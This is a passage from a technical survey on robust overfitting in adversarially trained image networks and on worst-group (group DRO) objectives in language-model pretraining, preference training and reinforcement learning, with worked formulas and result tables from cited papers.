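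Without an attack, a model can pass through every noisy label at almost no cost. It follows the smooth function nearly everywhere and has a narrow spike at each training input, and a new input almost never falls on a spike. An attack can move the input onto one. With $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, roughly $nr^d$ of them lie within reach of a given test input, and the attack can choose the one with the largest noise. Peng and Yang show that the lowest worst-case error of any model that fits the labels closely is of the order

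$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+nr^{d}$$

as long as $nr^d$ is small, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true function. The first two terms are the best that any method can do, and the third is the price of fitting the labels. Once $nr^d$ is no longer small, the error stops shrinking as data accumulate. For a fixed $r$ it eventually grows with more data, because there are more spikes within reach.

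Peng and Yang's simulations show the same effect. With 80 training inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, about two lie within 0.05 of a typical test input. A smooth regression had a median squared error of 0.07 without an attack and 0.16 when the attack could move inputs by 0.05. They then changed this regression at the training inputs only, so that it came within 0.3 of every label. The error without an attack stayed at 0.07, but the error under attack rose to 0.49.

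The result covers every method that fits the labels closely, so better architectures can't avoid it. A method can keep the best possible rate if it may miss each label by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. The largest noise value among $n$ examples is also of that order, so in effect the method must not fit the noise. However, the theorem concerns regression with noise on every label and compares final models, so it doesn't explain why a classifier's error first falls and then rises.

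### Hard examples

Correctly labeled examples can cause the same trouble if the network can't learn what they have in common. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for such examples among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and kept the version of each network from its best epoch. They then counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack.

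| Network | Images that all 60 networks misclassified | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| Wide ResNet 34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Larger networks learn many of the images that smaller ones cannot, so most of these images are probably labeled correctly. Lee and Chung argue that the smaller networks can't represent the features that would make the images easy to classify under attack. If training continues, a smaller network can lower its loss on these images only by memorizing their noise.

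They prove this for a two-layer network on simulated data. Each input has one patch with a signal and others with random noise. The network can use the signal in most examples, but in a few the signal points in a direction in which the network's weights must stay zero. As training goes on, the network memorizes the noise patches of those few examples until the memorized noise outweighs the signal it learned from the rest. Similarly, in the group setting, the network memorizes minority examples because the feature it relies on gives them the wrong label.

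The theorem applies only when the number of hard examples grows no faster than the logarithm of the input dimension. That logarithm is about 8 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas real datasets contain thousands of hard examples. The number of hard examples also does not by itself predict how much a network overfits. Error rose by 8.2 points in the Wide ResNet that Rice and colleagues trained and by 5.3 points in a ResNet18 in Wei and colleagues' experiments, although the Wide ResNet had about a third as many hard images. The two runs used different settings, but a larger network may also memorize its remaining hard images more easily.

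Soft labels provide a more direct test. In adversarial distillation, the network learns from a robust teacher network's probabilities instead of from labels that put all the probability on one class. With two classes, a teacher that gives an example a probability of one half pushes the student's score towards zero, so the student gains nothing from memorizing that example. If the teacher gives the correct class 99%, the student needs a score of about 4.6 to match it, which it can reach on a hard example only by memorizing. Consistent with this, Lee and Chung found that a teacher taken from the best epoch reduced overfitting in a student of the same kind, while a teacher from the last epoch made it worse. The teacher's uncertainty on hard images was a strong indicator of how robust the student became.

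### Overfitting without noise

Robust overfitting does not require noisy labels or hard examples. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear models whose labels are an exact function of the input. It considers only perturbations at right angles to the unit-length true parameter vector $\theta^*$, so none of them changes the correct label.

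Their regression result concerns models trained on unperturbed data and attacked only at test time. The error of the fitted vector has two parts. Let $a$ be the squared error along $\theta^*$, and $b$ the squared length of whatever the fitted vector contains at right angles to it. Without an attack, the expected squared error is $a+b$. An attack of length $\epsilon$ raises it to

$$a+(1+\epsilon^2)\,b+\sqrt{\tfrac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\,b\,(a+b)}.$$

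The attack can change the prediction only through the part at right angles, so $b$ matters more. Penalizing the squared size of the parameters shrinks the whole vector, which raises $a$ and lowers $b$. The table gives the formulas' values for twice as many parameters as examples and $\epsilon=0.4$.

| Penalty | $a$ | $b$ | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fits all the data) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
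| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The exact fit is best without an attack, but under attack a moderate penalty is slightly better, even though there is no noise for it to suppress. With eight times as many parameters as examples, the exact fit has an error of 1.09 under attack, worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero for every input.

Donhauser and colleagues used adversarial training for classification. When a linear classifier can fit all the perturbed data, gradient descent converges to the max-margin classifier for that data. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 8,000 inputs, this classifier had a higher error under attack than classifiers trained with a penalty or with early stopping.

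They conjecture that the cause is how the weights spread over the inputs. In their data a single input determines the label, but to keep a margin on every one of the 1,000 examples, the classifier has to put some weight on many irrelevant inputs. An attack that changes every input by 0.1 can lower the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1, the score can drop by 0.1 if all the weight is on one input and by 1.0 if it is spread evenly over 100. A penalty favors a large average margin instead of a margin on every example, which leaves the weights more concentrated.

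Oddly, flipping some training labels at random lowered the unpenalized classifier's error under attack. With enough wrong labels, the classifier could no longer fit all the data, so it reached a different solution from the max-margin one. The penalized classifier was still better, and Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend adding wrong labels.

The theorems apply only to linear models with normally distributed inputs. The evidence for neural networks is one experiment in which small networks learned to distinguish handwritten ones from threes, using a dataset without ambiguous images. Early stopping again improved accuracy under attack. Still, this explanation comes closest to the one for group DRO, since both depend on which perfect fit gradient descent tends to find.

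### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that a network learns and later abandons features that belong to more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help separate a car from a bird or a frog, but they also raise the score for truck. Once the training loss is low, that raised score accounts for a noticeable part of the remaining loss, which the network can reduce by relying on features that only cars have.

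They measured the effect on CIFAR-10. For each class, they computed how much each last-layer feature contributes to the class's score on attacked test images, then compared the classes by the cosine similarity of these contributions. The sum of the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes ranges from 0 to 90 and is higher when the classes share more features.

| Limit per pixel | Accuracy under attack, best epoch | Accuracy under attack, last epoch | Similarity, best epoch | Similarity, last epoch |
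|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

With a perturbation limit of 2/255, similarity did not differ significantly between the best and the last network, and robust overfitting was mild. The difference in similarity and the overfitting both grew as the limit rose to 8/255. Above 8/255, the loss of accuracy shrank from 5.3 points to 3.2, and the fall in similarity shrank too. Wei and colleagues suggest that a strong attack prevents the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to abandon. Similarity also fell between the best and the last epoch on two other image datasets, with a limit on the length of the perturbation, and in a vision transformer.

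In a simplified linear model with three classes, adversarial training provably sets the weight on shared features to zero above a certain perturbation limit, although a positive weight would always make correct classification under attack more likely. Softer labels raise that limit.

This evidence is mostly correlational. Similarity and accuracy fall together, but a network that memorizes individual images might lose its shared features as a side effect. The success of soft labels doesn't show that losing shared features causes the drop in accuracy either, because soft labels reduce the incentive to memorize hard images as well as the incentive to drop shared features.

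### Remedies

Rice and colleagues tuned the usual remedies for overfitting and compared them on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18. The table gives test error under adversarial attack.

| Method | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout (masking a random patch of each image) | 46.7 | 48.8 |
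| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images with labels from another network | 40.2 | 47.1 |

The weight penalty that made group DRO work on Waterbirds and CelebA helped little in adversarial training. Penalties strong enough to stop the overfitting also kept the network from learning well. Augmenting the training images worked better than penalties but no better than early stopping.

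Extra data gave the only clear improvement, and only when combined with early stopping. The size of this improvement is uncertain because that network's error fluctuated with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five passes, so its lowest test error is partly due to chance. Its final error of 47.1% is no better than that of early stopping alone.

Later remedies include distillation and regularization that steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on it. Wei and colleagues cite a result in which distillation raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Their own network reached 47.8% at its best epoch without distillation, so early stopping alone may provide much of that gain, although the two figures may come from different attacks. Lee and Chung add that a more robust teacher doesn't reliably produce a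 more robust student.

Perturbing the weights during training also helps against a related failure, catastrophic overfitting, which occurs when training uses a single-step attack. The network's accuracy against a stronger attack then drops suddenly to nearly zero. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images exposes this failure, whereas robust overfitting doesn't show on the training images at all. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) traces catastrophic overfitting to shortcuts that appear robust but aren't, and uses weight perturbations to disrupt them. Lin also reports that in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting, networks memorize particular training patterns too strongly.

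Another proposal is to give the attack and training different objectives. In the usual formulation, the attack raises the same loss that training lowers, which makes it a zero-sum game. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues for a non-zero-sum game, in which the attack could, for example, aim directly at a wrong label while training lowers a smooth loss. A better-aimed attack gives the network training examples closer to the worst case, but a large enough network may still fit all of them. Testing whether this change removes robust overfitting therefore requires measuring test error under attack over a long training run.

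## Worst-case objectives in large language models

Group DRO stops helping once a model can fit every training example. Large language models come close to that point in some stages of training but not in others. Researchers have tried worst-group objectives at each stage: pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text; preference training, which moves it towards answers people prefer; and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems.

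### Pretraining

Next-word loss stays well above zero, so group weights can still change which kinds of text the model learns best. But some text is harder to predict than other text, however good the model is.

| Source | Model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

With a step size of 0.01, 100 group DRO updates would give forum posts about 4.5 times the weight of articles, although the model has little left to learn from the posts. If the updates used the excess loss instead, articles would get about 1.35 times the weight of forum posts.

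*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren et al., 2019) introduced a correction that uses topics as groups and subtracts the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, from each topic's loss. The difference is called the excess loss. A model trained this way on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news, then tested on reviews alone, had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training. However, a bigram model is a weak reference, and random strings would still be the worst group. It does as well as any model on random strings, so their excess loss is zero, while a good model beats it by a wide margin on articles, so their excess loss is negative.

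DoReMi, a 2023 method by Xie and others, uses a stronger reference. It has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference, with sources such as web pages, books and code as the groups.
3. Average the group weights over that run and use them as sampling proportions for a large model, which then trains in the ordinary way.

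DoReMi used a model with 280 million parameters to choose the training data mixture for one with 8 billion. On the Pile, a public collection of text, this mixture raised average accuracy on downstream tasks by 6.5 points. The large model never trains on a worst-case objective, because DoReMi uses group DRO only to choose the mixture. RegMix, which Liu and others proposed in 2024, does not use a worst-case objective at all. It trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression that predicts performance from the mixture. Liu and others report that it matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation.

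The trade-off between sources should shrink as models grow. If the text shows which source it comes from, a large enough model can approach the lowest achievable loss on every source at once.

### Preference training

Preference data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person or another model preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it computes the margin

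$$m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

and minimizes $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1.

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the logarithmic loss of a two-class classifier with score $m$, so it approaches zero only as the margin $m$ grows without limit. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* that DPO tends to neglect the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that it then learns to prefer the winning answer with probability one.

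Long answers make this easy. A loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6, which is a total change of 46 in log-probability when $\beta=0.1$. If both answers have 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model only has to change the probability of each token by about 12%.

Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO to the DPO loss by minimizing the largest average loss of any group. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the weight update favors groups whose loss has been high so far and scales by group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. The method is usually abbreviated GRPO, which also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.

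Group-robust DPO can trade performance on one group for performance on another when the groups disagree about the same answers. Suppose most people in a large group prefer one answer, most people in a small group prefer the other, and the prompt doesn't reveal which group is asking. No model can satisfy both groups, so DPO favors the large group's answer, while the group-robust version learns a compromise. But if the prompt names the group, or the groups ask about different subjects, a large model can fit every group's preferences at once, and the group weights lose their effect as training continues.

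Ramesh and colleagues also have a version based on identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims to prevent overfitting. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the IPO loss as $(m-\tfrac12)^2$, so the best margin is $\tfrac12$ instead of infinity. This stops the model from becoming ever more confident, but a model that brings every pair to that margin has exactly zero loss in every group. By the earlier theorems for linear and very wide networks, positive group weights also don't change where gradient descent ends under squared loss. IPO therefore bounds the margins but doesn't remove the reason group weights stop mattering.

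Group DRO also raises the weight of groups with many mislabeled pairs. If an annotator swapped the two answers, the loss on that pair stays high, and loss alone doesn't distinguish a badly labeled group from a neglected one. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, the best weight for a token falls exponentially with the product of the probability that its label is wrong and the size of its gradient.

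### Group weights in a tri-level method

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine group weights with two other worst cases. One perturbs the numerical representation of the prompt, much as adversarial training perturbs pixels. The other assumes that up to a share $\rho$ of the preference labels could be wrong, which changes the loss on a pair to

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0).$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and ½, the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho=0.05$, this margin is 2.9 and the loss there is 0.20. The training loss can no longer reach zero, but this alone doesn't make group weights matter. If $\rho$ is the same for all groups, a model that can bring every pair to the best margin minimizes every group's loss at once.

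Jian and Yang tested the method on short texts that express emotions. They trained two small language models to prefer completions according to a reward that mixed fear (80%) and anger (20%). They clustered the prompts and answers into six groups, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. The table gives the worst group's preference accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Test data | DPO | Group weights only | All three parts |
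|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Same group shares as in training | 77.8 | 77.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Equal group shares | 76.2 | 76.8 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Same group shares as in training | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Equal group shares | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.5 |

Jian and Yang state that their method reduces to that of Ramesh and colleagues when it uses only group weights. Across both models and all five test conditions, this version changed worst-group accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 points, with a mean of +0.35. The standard deviation between runs was often more than a point, so this is not a clear gain. The full method did much better on the smaller model, and most of that improvement came from perturbing the prompts, which alone reached 80.4% on the test with equal group shares.

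Vanishing loss is one possible reason for the weak result, but the setup may also have contributed. The method limits how far the group weights can move from the training shares, and the largest limit that Jian and Yang tried was a total variation distance of 0.2. Equal weights for the six groups are 0.32 away from the training shares, so the method could not reach the equal mixture on which they tested it. It could raise the smallest group's weight from 3% to 23% at most. The original form of group DRO has no such limit.

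The groups may also be unsuitable because Jian and Yang clustered the text itself. The model can in principle tell such groups apart and perform well on all of them, so there may have been no conflict between them. Jian and Yang also chose their settings by average validation accuracy, which can favor models that neglect small groups. They report the learning rate and the search ranges but not the training loss by group, so we can't tell whether the loss had vanished.

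Their theory doesn't settle the question either. They prove that the trained parameters approach the ideal ones at a rate of about $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples in that group. But the bound also contains the square root of the number of parameters divided by the group size, so it guarantees little for a model that has more parameters than the smallest group has examples.

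Rakhmasari and colleagues compared the group-robust method with DPO on 100 held-out questions about European financial regulation. Both methods produced more concise answers than ordinary fine-tuning and the highest citation scores among the fine-tuned models. These results are averages over all questions, so they don't show whether group weights helped the worst group.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems

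In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares the attempts at one problem with each other. If attempt $j$ has reward $r_j$ (1 if correct, −1 if not), its advantage is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, with a tiny constant added to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

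Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add worst-case weights over groups of problems. They sort the problems into ten bins by difficulty, which they measure by how often at least one of eight attempts has recently been correct. Problems move to other bins as the model improves, so no one has to label the groups. They tried two methods separately:

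- **Weights by bin.** Each bin has a running average of its loss. The advantages of its problems are multiplied by the exponential of 0.65 times this average, up to a cap of 15.
- **Attempts by bin.** Every problem normally gets four attempts. This method gives some bins as few as two and others as many as twelve, while keeping the mean at four.

The experiments used three sizes of the Qwen3 model, trained on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

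| Model | Baseline | Weights by bin | Attempts by bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are consistent, at about 5 to 7 points, but they are in overall accuracy. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, with no measure of variation between runs. The only worst-group result comes from a small study on the MATH benchmark, where weighting by bin raised worst-group accuracy on a single attempt from 33.9% to 39.6%. A simpler version of group DRO reached 37.7%. The groups in that study can't have been the ten difficulty bins, because about 24 groups carried substantial weight.

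The method also differs from group DRO in what it treats as a high loss. The advantages for each problem add up to zero. If one of four attempts is correct, for example, it has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. By the paper's formulas, the average loss on any problem, easy or hard, is therefore zero when an update begins, except for a small penalty for distance from the starting model, so the loss doesn't directly measure how often the model fails. This may explain why the weights shifted towards problems that the model could already solve some of the time, which Panaganti and colleagues call the reasoning frontier, instead of concentrating on the hardest bin. The gains may come from training on problems of suitable difficulty and not from protecting the worst group.

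The weights are also less extreme than in group DRO, where even a small, lasting difference in loss eventually puts nearly all the weight on one group. Here a lasting difference of 1 between two bins gives a weight ratio of only 1.9, because the running average doesn't accumulate.

### Whether the reward can saturate

A problem contributes to learning only if some of its four attempts succeed and others fail, because every advantage is zero when all four are correct or all four are wrong. The table gives the chance of a mixed result when the attempts are independent.

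| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance of a mixed result in four attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 99% | 4% |

Saturation is therefore possible in principle. Once the model solves every training problem on every attempt, all the advantages are zero, so the bin weights have no effect. All the problems would also be in the same bin, leaving only one group. A model with billions of parameters has room to memorize 14,100 final answers, so it could easily exhaust the problem set.

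The reward also gives no gradient on problems that the model never solves. Image classification has no counterpart to this, because a misclassified training image has a large loss and a large gradient. Giving the hardest group more weight therefore can't help until some attempt succeeds, but sampling more attempts can, because it makes a first success more likely.

The runs of Panaganti and colleagues show partial progress towards saturation. By step 430, the largest model had most problems in the two easiest bins and almost none in the hardest. The smallest model still had about 45% of problems in the hardest bin at step 605. But a problem can enter the easiest bin with a success rate of only 25% per attempt, which gives a 90% chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Many problems in that bin would still produce a mix of successes and failures, so the reward had probably not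 saturated.

The paper reports more of the relevant settings than most, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model (a coefficient of 0.001), the training length (1,000 steps) and the use of the best checkpoint, which amounts to early stopping. If each step uses 256 problems, 1,000 steps are about 18 passes over the training set. The benchmark problems come from different collections from the training problems, so the difference between training and test results doesn't show how much the model memorized. Measuring memorization would take held-out problems from the same source as the training set and a run that continues well past the best checkpoint.

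### Fine-tuning on small datasets

We would most expect the original failure when fine-tuning on small datasets. The clearest evidence is still the 2019 experiment on BERT, in which group DRO lost nearly all its advantage over ERM once training ran long enough to fit the data. Modern language models are far larger than BERT, so they are unlikely to lack the capacity to fit a few thousand examples. Whether they do fit them depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

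Recent studies rarely separate these effects. Fodeh and colleagues lowered validation loss on their small dataset with a stronger weight penalty, which points to overfitting but doesn't show whether the training loss had reached zero. Rakhmasari and colleagues also had little data, with 2,138 source questions before they set any aside for testing. A useful test would be to continue training past the usual stopping point and record each group's training and test loss, with and without group weights. If the weights made less difference as the training losses approached zero, the cause would be the same as in image networks.

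### Near-zero worst-case loss and unseen groups

A worst-group training loss of zero means only that the model fits the training examples in every listed group. The model may still do badly on new examples from those groups, as can happen on Waterbirds.

Held-out examples can bound a model's error rate on known groups. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 independent held-out examples from a group, its error rate on that group is below about 3% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.3%. The examples must not have been used for training or for choosing the settings.

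For an unseen group, a guarantee needs an assumption about how much the group resembles the known ones. If its distribution of inputs and labels is within a total variation distance $t$ of some mixture of known groups, then

$$\text{error on the new group}\;\le\;\max_g\,(\text{test error on group } g)+t.$$

With a worst known error of 3% and $t=0.1$, the new group's error is at most 13%. If the new group shares no inputs with the others, $t$ is 1 and the bound is at least 100%, so it doesn't limit the error. The training loss doesn't appear in the bound.

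Jian and Yang tested the effect of reversing the reward to 80% anger and 20% fear. With Llama-3.2-1B, the full method beat DPO by 1.4 points in the worst group under the original reward, but the two were level under the reversed reward, at 81.3% and 81.4%. With the smaller Qwen model, the full method kept a lead of about 4 points, so the benefit didn't transfer consistently.

Panaganti and colleagues suggest using worst-case training for safety, with future objectives that target unsafe tool use, brittle shortcuts and overconfident false claims. If each of these behaviors were a group, a near-zero worst-case loss would show that the model avoids them on the training prompts. To learn whether it also avoids behaviors that weren't listed as groups, researchers would have to leave whole categories of behavior out of training and test on them, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did with image domains.
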